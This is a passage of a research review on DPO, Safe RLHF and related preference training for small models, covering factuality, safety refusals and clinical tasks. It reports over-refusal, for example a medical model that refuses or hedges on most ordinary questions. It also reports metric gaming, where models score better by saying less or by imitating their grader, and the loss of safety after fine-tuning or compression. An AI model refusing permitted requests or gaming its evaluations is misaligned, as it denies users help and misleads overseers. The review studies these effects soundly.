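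FactScore is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so it is undefined for an answer with no claims. The developer has to choose a score for such answers, and a high score will reward the model for making no claims.

Chaduvula and colleagues report neither abstention rates nor answer lengths, so it is unclear how much F-DPO's models gained by saying less. They describe the TruthfulQA answers as more cautious and concise. But widespread abstention is unlikely, because their labelling prompt treated vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, and GPT-4o-mini rated F-DPO's answers as more helpful than the base models' on the main test. In a clinic, leaving out a dangerous drug interaction can be as harmful as inventing one, so anyone repeating the experiment should report how often the model declines to answer, how long its answers are and how many facts from a fixed checklist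 they include.

### When the facts are in the prompt

If training mainly draws out knowledge a model already has, larger models should gain more from it, and Chaduvula and colleagues report that they did. F-DPO cut the hallucination rate by 89% in Qwen2.5 14B and by 31% in Llama 3.2 1B. But Gemma 2 9B started at the same 7.2% as Qwen2.5 14B and its rate fell by only 6%, so the model family matters at least as much as size.

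The pattern reverses when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) used DPO to make one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts more faithful to their sources. They generated two similar summaries of each text and scored both with two automatic metrics that take little compute. One metric measures similarity to the source, and the other checks whether the source implies the summary. They kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed 27–37% of the pairs.

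The next table shows a separate consistency score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the news summaries.

| Model | Parameters | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 0.4 billion | 61.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.2 |

BART, the smallest model and one of the oldest, improved the most and overtook the untrained Llama. Some of BART's errors may have come from its earlier SFT, since human-written reference summaries sometimes contain unsupported statements. Agreement between metrics was important because using one metric alone sometimes made the Llama and DeepSeek models worse. On Reddit posts, RLHF with people's overall preferences lowered the consistency scores of all three models tested by 1 to 12 points.

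These models also became more consistent partly by including less in their summaries. When GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality, it chose the summaries from before DPO in seven of eight comparisons, mostly because they contained more detail. Ye and colleagues also tried using the metric scores directly as rewards for reinforcement learning. This often made the model lose its earlier abilities unless the model and the metric were both large, whereas DPO never did.

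A clinic using a 1- or 3-billion-parameter model may do better to put a drug's official information in the prompt and train the model to stay faithful to it. The preference pairs should favour answers that include the necessary warnings and make no false claims, because a model trained only to avoid false claims may learn to leave the warnings out.

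## Preference data built for safety

Accurate answers, such as instructions for poisoning someone, can still do harm. To train a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer therefore needs different preference pairs from those used to improve factual accuracy.

A typical safety pair starts with a harmful request. As *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected answer complies. The chosen answer can also offer something useful, such as ways to calm down when a frustrated user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing.

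### Why one ranking mixes two aims

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while another is complete and well organised. The complete answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer, so a labeller who can record only one preference has to decide which quality matters more. Labellers decide this differently, and they agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on a single overall ranking, compared with 69.0% when ranking helpfulness alone and 66.5% when ranking safety alone.

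A ranking also doesn't show whether either answer is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the answers in two popular datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. HH-RLHF includes ordinary questions on which labellers preferred the more helpful answer, so many of those pairs aren't mistakes, but they teach a model nothing about refusing. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left roughly 11,000 of 93,000.

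### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues separated the two judgements. Their labellers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. A second network, the cost model, learned to give higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss on each pair is

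−log σ(c_worse − c_better) − log σ(s_worse · c_worse) − log σ(s_better · c_better),

where c is the cost and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The label terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost under a limit. With the usual KL penalty, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the goal as maximising

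E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

In practice, training applies the limit as a penalty. PPO in effect maximises r − λ·c, where r is the reward and c is the cost, and λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.2, the harmful answer scores 2.6 and the refusal 1.4. At λ = 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal 3. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the moderate values did worse than an adjustable λ.

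After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to human labellers. People also found the final model more helpful, by a margin equivalent to preferring it in about 89 of 100 comparisons. Some of the gain comes from better data, because the researchers collected new harmful prompts between rounds. The model is also now outdated.

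A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give some seriously unsafe answers. If 10% of answers have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires stronger statistical evidence that a model meets its limit, and tests this approach on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model. The cost model's ranking term has to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost, and the paper lists harmless exchanges that the cost model scored as unsafe.

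Safe RLHF also needs a lot of memory because it uses a reward model and a cost model, each with its own value model. By the same arithmetic as for PPO, training a 3-billion-parameter policy this way takes about 162 gigabytes, not counting activations, which is three times as much as DPO.

### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds the safety limit into DPO. Its limit is stricter because the policy must never give an unsafe answer, which is equivalent to giving every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. The formula for π* then gives unsafe answers zero probability, and under Bradley–Terry a safe answer is always preferred to an unsafe one, regardless of helpfulness.

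A developer can therefore impose the limit by editing the data. This requires a helpfulness ranking for each pair and a safety label for each answer.

- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

Kim and colleagues prove that DPO on the edited pairs has the same ideal solution as the original problem, as long as the reference model gives safe answers some probability. F-DPO applies similar logic when it swaps factual and hallucinated answers.

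SafeDPO also has an optional margin, Δ. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss becomes −log σ(β·m − Δ), where m is the gap that DPO normally trains on. At β = 0.1, Δ = 10 has the same effect as F-DPO's margin of 100. The margin doesn't change the ideal solution, because the ideal gap for these pairs is already infinite. But training stops long before the gap gets that large, so the margin affects the resulting model. *BSO* (2026) calls it a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. In the experiments, safety was high at every Δ from 0 to 20, but Δ = 50 made answers less helpful.

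SafeDPO's swaps matter more than its margin. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO on the helpfulness rankings produced safe answers 38.6% of the time, according to a separate cost model. Dropping every pair with an unsafe preferred answer raised this to 50.5%, and SafeDPO reached 97.2%. SafeDPO swaps exactly the pairs in which helpfulness and safety conflict, so removing them discards the most useful examples. SafeDPO models with 1.5, 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters gave safe answers 95.5–97.9% of the time, with no clear trend by size.

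Whether SafeDPO beats Safe RLHF depends on the grader. Human judges rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe, and about half of each model's answers as helpful. GPT-4 rated every SafeDPO answer on the main test as safe, so it was probably too lenient. A reward model almost identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF gave Safe RLHF 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 1.3. With a different reward model and three training runs per method, SafeDPO led by 4.4 to 3.2. Safe RLHF took about 25 times as long to train, which is the clearest difference between the two methods.

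### SFT, DPO or both

Even a very small model can learn from this kind of data, but the evidence on safety is weak. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model from 2022, on HH-RLHF.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
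| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

SFT scored higher than DPO on both measures, and combining the two gave the best average. According to the paper's abstract, the combination scored highest on every measure, but SFT alone produced more harmless answers. Each percentage comes from only 50 prompts, so the gap between 48% and 44% is two answers. The rise in helpfulness from 22% to 66% is too large to be chance.

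The comparison was also unfair to DPO. SFT ran for two epochs, whereas DPO ran for one and used LoRA. When used alone, DPO also started from a base model that often produced empty or irrelevant text. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also found that the two stages work best in sequence, though for different reasons. In that study, SFT alone did little for safety, and DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse.

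In Pant's study, a reward model gave each answer a single score. An answer to a violent prompt counted as harmless if it scored at least −3, and an answer to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2. A refusal that scored low for being unhelpful could therefore count as harmful, so the grading again mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. The reward model was also trained partly on HH-RLHF, the same dataset used to train the models it graded.

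### Overfitting on safety pairs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO overfits safety pairs because a model often understands one answer better than the other. They measure understanding by mutual information, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer's tokens. For harmful prompts, mutual information tends to be higher for the safe answer, perhaps because refusals are so predictable. Training can then reduce the loss by closely fitting the answer the model understands better, without teaching it a general preference for safety.

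To test this, the researchers split 20,000 pairs in half by the size of the gap in mutual information. Training on the large-gap half separated chosen and rejected answers more widely, but training on the small-gap half produced safer models. The evidence is thin. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the small-gap half's advantage was 1.3 percentage points (four answers) on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject and 4 points (eight answers) on the 200 harmful requests in XSTest.

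Their method, balanced DPO, changes the loss to

−log σ(w_c · r̂_chosen − w_r · r̂_rejected),

where r̂ is the implicit reward. If I_c and I_r are the mutual information of the chosen and rejected answers, the weights are

w_c = 2·I_r^α / (I_c^α + I_r^α) and w_r = 2·I_c^α / (I_c^α + I_r^α).

The better-understood answer, meaning the one with higher mutual information, gets the smaller weight. At the paper's setting of α = 1.5, a chosen refusal with twice the mutual information of the rejected harmful answer gets a weight of 0.52, and the harmful answer gets 1.48. Another factor keeps each update about as large as in standard DPO. Training then pushes the harmful answer down nearly three times as hard as it pushes the refusal up, so developers should watch for likelihood displacement.

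The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a safe reply, according to a 14-billion-parameter LLM judge.

| Model (7 billion parameters each) | Test | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | StrongReject | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| | XSTest | 82.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| Mistral v0.3 | StrongReject | 47.1% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| | XSTest | 75.0% | 79.0% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
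| Vicuna v1.5 | StrongReject | 67.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% |
| | XSTest | 80.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |

Balanced DPO came first in every row, although its lead over SafeDPO on Mistral was only four answers on StrongReject and two on XSTest. Scores on short factual questions stayed at about 5%. Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, so they didn't measure over-refusal. All three models are the same size, so the results don't show whether the benefit depends on size.

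Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from versions without their original safety training. Standard DPO left the larger models much less safe than the smallest one. An alternative that presents easy pairs before hard ones, and updates the reference model between stages, kept harmful answers at 2–8% for all three sizes. Its advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points in the smallest model to 29 in the largest. Each of these results comes from a single run. But the method also cut harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9% in a separate test of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and three runs each.

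### The price in over-refusal

Safer models often refuse a larger share of harmless requests. Kim and colleagues used XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, to measure both safety and refusals of harmless requests. They counted partial refusals as refusals. SACPO, one of the methods in the table, uses DPO to train a model first for helpfulness and then for safety.

| Training (7-billion-parameter models) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
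|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness rankings | 85.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings | 18.5% | 4.0% |
| SACPO | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 0% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO answered none of the 200 harmful requests, although its true rate of answering such requests could be as high as about 1.5%. But it refused 31 harmless requests, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF.

Which model is better depends on what users ask. Suppose 10,000 requests include 500 that only sound dangerous and 20 that are harmful. At these rates, SafeDPO would refuse 62 of the 500 and answer none of the 20, while Safe RLHF would refuse 16 and answer about 3. SafeDPO would therefore refuse about 15 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented. That is worthwhile if the harmful answers could get someone killed, but probably not if they are only rude.

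Other small models refuse far more. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested a small Qwen model that refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of benign ones. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model complied with only about 80% of benign requests after either of two kinds of safety training. Harder test prompts explain some of the difference, since the low refusal rates of Janiak and colleagues' models were on ordinary instructions. But over-refusal can be avoided, as the models that Kumar and colleagues trained on their cleaned pairs refused almost no harmless prompts on XSTest.

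### Why the first few tokens matter

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), a study of Gemma and Llama 2 models, found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. If the model starts with "I'm sorry", the rest of the refusal tends to follow.

The DPO loss makes this kind of shortcut easy because the model can widen the gap between the two answers through the opening tokens alone. The pair's weight in training then shrinks, so the later tokens change little. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) uses the same pattern in a method that emphasises the start of each answer. The method raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's share of safe replies to 82.1%, compared with 45.2% with DPO.

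The effect extends past the opening, however. Kumar and colleagues found that standard DPO lowered the average log-probability of tokens 20 to 100 in an unsafe answer by 3.3, making a typical token about 27 times less likely. Their own method lowered it by 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that models' internal states still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones far into the text, even when the model keeps writing.

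Deliberate attempts to bypass refusals still often succeed. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to shallow training that teaches models to reject requests without much reasoning about harm.

### Whether the training lasts

Later fine-tuning can also undo safety training by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples. The models had answered almost no harmful requests before, but some answered up to 85.7% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who tested only the new skill could easily miss the loss of safety.

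Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety didn't help, because they did about as much damage as random examples or those that conflicted most. Guo and colleagues found that the model's internal signal for refusal survived, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it in the last layers. This explains why a few safety examples could restore refusals, and why starting each reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers. LoRA limited the early damage but protected less as the fine-tuning data grew. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety after LoRA training on school word problems for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), though harmful training data did more damage.

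The effect of compression is harder to predict. Many people run small models in 4-bit copies, which take about a quarter of the memory. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a 5-percentage-point lower rate of complying with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so it hadn't become better at telling them apart. In a separate stress test, a 4-bit copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced harmful text 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Another common 4-bit format didn't change either model significantly, and 8-bit copies had no clear effect on the rates.

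Pruning, which removes parts of the network, can do more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removing layers from several small models lowered their refusal rates for unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. Pruning can also improve safety if it targets the weights behind unsafe behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), this approach cut a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate of unsafe answers to 4.3%. Developers therefore need to repeat the safety tests after all fine-tuning and compression, on the exact file that users will run.

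### Would a separate filter work better?

Some developers prefer to leave safety to a filter, a separate model that checks each request or answer and blocks harmful ones. An advantage for small models is that fine-tuning or compressing the assistant doesn't change the filter. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after generation in addition to safety training. No study seems to have compared a filter with safety training on the same small model, so the evidence is indirect.

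Safe RLHF's cost model also sorts answers into safe and harmful, so its accuracy gives a rough idea of how well a filter could work. It was right 95.6% of the time in the first round of training but only about 85% in later rounds, perhaps because the remaining harmful answers were harder to spot. A filter that was right 86% of the time on both safe and harmful answers would block 14% of the safe ones. Alpaca originally gave harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts, and the filter would reduce that to about 7%. Safety training alone reduced it to 2.5%. Adding the filter after training would leave about 0.3%, if it did equally well on the harmful answers that training had missed.

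A larger filter may still miss many harmful replies. Kaya used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a judge and found harm in 21.1% of the smaller Qwen model's replies in the stress test, compared with 38.3% according to human labels. Much of the disagreement was over replies that a length limit cut off just as they began to comply. A filter that checks answers while the assistant is still writing them would face the same difficulty.

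Filters also take memory. Llama Guard 3, a filter with 8 billion parameters, needs 16 gigabytes in 16-bit format, while a 3-billion-parameter assistant needs 6. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes a compromise that leaves the assistant's weights unchanged and balances reward against a safety penalty as the assistant generates each answer.

The claim that a filter protects a small model better than training does is therefore unproven. A developer who expects to keep fine-tuning the assistant still has good reason to add a filter, but the filter's mistakes add to the assistant's own over-refusal. If the assistant refuses 3% of harmless requests and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, about 8% of harmless requests go unanswered.

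## Medicine and other high-stakes uses

Researchers testing small models in medicine have mostly asked whether DPO improves a model that has already had SFT, rather than whether a clinic should choose DPO or RLHF. One team compared DPO with a form of reinforcement learning on real patients' records, but none of the trials below used standard RLHF, with a reward model trained on clinicians' preferences.

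### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on several clinical tasks. The models had to recognise urinary tract infections in short case descriptions, answer open-ended exam questions about diagnosis and treatment, summarise discharge notes, and decide whether a patient's message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. Every training set had fewer than 5,000 examples, a number that a single hospital could realistically collect.

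The table reports F1 scores for the classification tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama 3: start | Llama 3: SFT | Llama 3: SFT, then DPO | Mistral: start | Mistral: SFT | Mistral: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (correct) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
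| Summaries (rated 1–5 by GPT-4) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Who should reply (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.52 for Mistral's SFT score on who should reply, but its results section gives 0.58.)

The exam results are the most convincing because physicians graded the answers and rarely disagreed. DPO added about 33 correct answers out of 410 for Llama 3 and 29 for Mistral, more than chance would explain. But Mistral, the better of the two models, still got 60% of the questions wrong. Llama 3's starting score of 7% is surprisingly low, so part of its improvement may come from learning the form of answer the graders expected.

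DPO did not improve results on the infection task, where SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score. On messages, DPO helped both models decide who should reply, but it improved decisions about urgency only for Llama 3.

The F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. An F1 of 0.9 for urgent messages could mean that the model caught all of them but raised some false alarms, or that it missed 18% of them and raised no false alarms. A clinic would much prefer the first model.

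Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO teaches more complex patterns because it also shows the model wrong answers. The message results don't fit this explanation well. Each decision had only two options, so the right answer already implied the wrong one and DPO added no information. Yet Llama 3's score for deciding who should reply rose from 0.58 to 0.74 after DPO. This may be because DPO concentrates on examples the model still gets wrong, or because the model received more training.

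The study can't separate these explanations. The DPO models had the same training as the SFT models plus a DPO run, which used more computing time than SFT. No model spent that extra time on more SFT instead. DPO also had an extra setting to tune, β, which gave the researchers more versions to choose from. However, they stopped SFT when the validation error levelled off, so more SFT might not have helped.

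The summary scores are weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 then graded the results. DPO therefore trained the models to write more like their grader. A gain of 0.10 to 0.13 on a five-point scale could come largely from that resemblance, and it doesn't show whether the summaries kept the facts a physician needs.

DPO may help less when a model has very little medical knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026) applied it to a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. Training greatly widened the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy hardly changed. Widening the gap on questions the model already gets right doesn't increase accuracy.

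### Planning infertility treatment

Liu and colleagues came closest to comparing DPO with reinforcement learning on real clinical work. They used 8,201 records from a hospital in Chengdu to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model to plan infertility treatment. For each patient, the model explained its reasoning and then gave the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment strategy, a protocol for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose. DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, started from the same SFT model and used about 1,500 training examples, including additional rare cases and cases that the SFT model often got wrong.

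GRPO's reward measured only how well an answer agreed with the patient's record. The treatment strategy and the stimulation protocol were worth 0.3 each, and the infertility type and the dose were worth 0.2 each. A dose within 25 international units of the recorded one earned full credit, and one within 50 earned half. An answer with the right type and strategy, the wrong protocol and a dose off by 40 units therefore scored 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. This was not RLHF in the usual sense, because nobody compared answers.

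The table gives results on the 821 test cases. The DPO model is the one-epoch version, which avoided the collapse seen in longer runs.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility correct | 92.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy correct | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation protocol correct | 63.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
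| At least one recorded diagnosis included | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Average dose error (international units) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

On the three-part average, GRPO beat DPO by 1.1 points and SFT by 0.4. Even its 2.7-point lead over SFT on treatment strategy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On these results alone, a clinic would have little reason to go beyond SFT.

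The average leaves out initial diagnosis, where the DPO model did poorly despite doing well on treatment decisions. After DPO, the share of answers that included at least one recorded diagnosis fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. Adding that measure to the average would increase GRPO's lead over DPO from about 1 point to 13.

This may be because the diagnosis is free text. The SFT model usually included a correct diagnosis, but its wording matched the record in full only 16% of the time. If the preference pairs treated the physicians' records as preferred and the SFT model's outputs as rejected, DPO would have made many correct diagnoses less likely because of their wording. GRPO's reward ignored the diagnosis, so it did not penalize these differences in wording.

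### What the specialists preferred

Two reproductive medicine specialists then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written which answer. They compared the SFT model's answer, the GRPO model's answer and the plan the patient's own doctors had recorded. The review did not include DPO.

| | SFT | GRPO | Recorded plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.6% |
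| Rating for reasoning (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | – |
| Rating for feasibility (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | – |
| Contained a hallucination | 18.5% | 15.0% | – |

Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, meaning that training raised the automatic scores while clinicians liked the answers less. They suggest this happened because GRPO's reward covered only the final decisions and not the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence that clinicians liked the answers less is weak. The ratings differed by only about a tenth of a point, and the differences were not significant after correction. The two specialists gave the same rating only 41% of the time. One preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of cases, and the other in 54%.

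The automatic tests treat the recorded plan as the correct answer, yet the specialists chose it least often. They may have been judging presentation, since the doctors' original notes were brief and ChatGPT-4o had drafted the reasoning attached to them. The size of a model's dosing error also had almost no relationship with how feasible the specialists thought its plan was. A clinic therefore can't conclude from this review that the SFT model's plans were better for patients, or assume that a higher automatic score means a better plan.

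The difference in hallucination rates, 37 versus 30 positive verdicts out of 200, could also easily be chance. The researchers counted any irrelevant or wrong information in the reasoning as a hallucination. Most cases were harmless, such as an invented breast cyst that didn't affect the treatment, but the specialists classed 10 of the 67 as potentially unsafe. The researchers concluded that neither model was ready for use with patients.

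GRPO also improved the model's recommendations for some treatments and worsened them for others. The model correctly recommended standard IVF for 443 of the 483 patients who had received it, up from 418 with SFT. But it identified only 52 of the 96 patients who had received standard sperm injection, down from 61. Doctors choose sperm injection mainly when there is a problem with the sperm, and the hospital kept semen results only in free-text notes, which may have made these cases harder to recognise. A reward that counts every correct case equally also favours the more common treatment in uncertain cases. That doesn't fully explain the changes, because GRPO also did better on a rare form of genetic testing, finding 10 of 16 cases instead of 7. A clinic should still check results for each treatment separately, since an overall gain can hide a loss for a smaller group.

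### Refusing harmful medical requests

AI medical assistants also have to refuse some requests, such as how to falsify a patient's records to justify a prescription. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to refuse such requests. They used CARES-18K, a set of more than 18,000 synthetic medical prompts at four levels of harm. Many of the prompts disguise the request through role play or indirect wording.

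GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a direct answer, a cautious reply or a refusal. Each combination of prompt and reply then received a score.

| Prompt | Direct answer | Cautious reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly harmful | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderately harmful | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Severely harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model's safety score is its average over all the prompts. If the four levels were equally common, a model that refused everything would score 0.75, because it would lose points only on the harmless prompts. Slightly fewer than a quarter of the actual test prompts are harmless, so the same model would score about 0.78.

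The headline 42% improvement in safety comes from Meditron, an 8-billion-parameter model with extra medical training, whose safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 after one round. But its over-refusal rate, which here includes cautious replies to harmless prompts, rose from 0.17 to 0.79. The model ended up scoring only slightly higher than it would have by refusing everything.

These two figures suggest that Meditron's average score on harmful prompts alone rose from about 0.50 to 0.98. The share of harmless questions it answered directly fell from 83% to 21%. An assistant like that would refuse or hedge on about four in five ordinary questions, such as what doctors consider when they refer someone to a specialist.

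Nghiem and colleagues chose between versions of a model with a formula that gives 60% of the weight to safety and 40% to avoiding over-refusal. Meditron's score fell from 0.67 to 0.57, so it became worse by the researchers' own standard. The procedure didn't catch this because each round compared only the two newly trained versions with each other. Adding the starting model to the comparison would easily fix this.

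The other models changed much less in the first round. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 went from 0.62 to 0.67, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 0.63 to 0.71, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral from 0.56 to 0.60. Mistral's over-refusal rate rose from 0.17 to 0.23.

Much of the difference between models came from who judged the training answers. At first, each model judged its own. The small Llama's ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o-mini's. After five rounds, its own ratings gave it a safety score of 0.84 and an over-refusal rate of 14% on the validation prompts. Meditron was a much poorer judge, and its ratings underestimated how strict it had become.

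The researchers then fine-tuned the small Llama to imitate GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and used it to judge Mistral's answers. Mistral's safety score rose from 0.54 after the first training step to 0.82 in the fifth round, when its over-refusal rate was 12%. This judge counted fewer refusals than GPT-4o-mini did, so the true rate was probably higher. Even so, a model can become much safer without becoming as unhelpful as Meditron did.

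In each round, the researchers first trained with KTO and then applied DPO to the result. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding DPO and can't show whether DPO is better than KTO, although the researchers report that KTO generally did better. In Meditron's second round with the fine-tuned judge, adding DPO raised the safety score from 0.70 to 0.81 and over-refusal from 6% to 31%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. A service that helps patients decide whether to see a doctor would lose much of its value, while the extra refusals might be justified in a tool that gives advice on dangerous drugs.

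### Removing a specific error from medical reports

DPO was more clearly successful in radiology, where the goal was to remove one well-defined mistake. Models that write reports on chest X-rays often compare the image with an earlier one they were not given. For example, a model might write that the heart's size is "unchanged". This comparison is invented, and the reader does not learn whether the size is normal.

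Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model that combined an image encoder with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took about 20,000 real reports that mentioned earlier examinations, had GPT-4 remove those references, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the edited reports to the originals. This reduced the number of lines that mentioned nonexistent examinations by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while automatic measures of clinical accuracy stayed about the same. The model is now old, but the method is still useful.

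GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references when editing the reports. DPO could still learn from the pairs because the rejected report contained more references than the chosen one.

Most lines in each pair were identical, so the researchers also tried giving less weight to lines that had nothing to do with earlier examinations, by multiplying their log-probabilities by a number γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at 0.5 the lines about earlier examinations count twice as much as the others, and at 0 only those lines count. Mask-DPO uses a similar idea for false sentences.

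Banerjee and colleagues trained their model for nearly ten passes through the data, saved a copy every 2,000 steps, and chose the one that wrote the best validation reports, judged by both clinical accuracy and references to earlier examinations. Choosing among saved copies made such long training less risky than the infertility model's collapse might suggest.

In *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to correct errors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that turns a physician's brief spoken notes into a full report. After SFT, the model still made mistakes when interpreting the notes required some inference. For example, when a note mentioned an enlarged gallbladder and gallstones, followed by "size 8.6 x 4.6", the model might give those measurements to the stones, although a physician would know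 that they describe the gallbladder.

A language model checked the SFT model's reports for errors and omissions, and the researchers paired 1,804 flawed reports with the physicians' originals for DPO. GPT-4.1 then rated the models' reports on 1,311 real cases. DPO raised accuracy from 4.56 to 4.74 out of 5 after ordinary SFT, and from 4.62 to 4.82 after SFT that included the hospital's report templates. GPT-4.1 itself scored 4.66 when given the same notes and templates.

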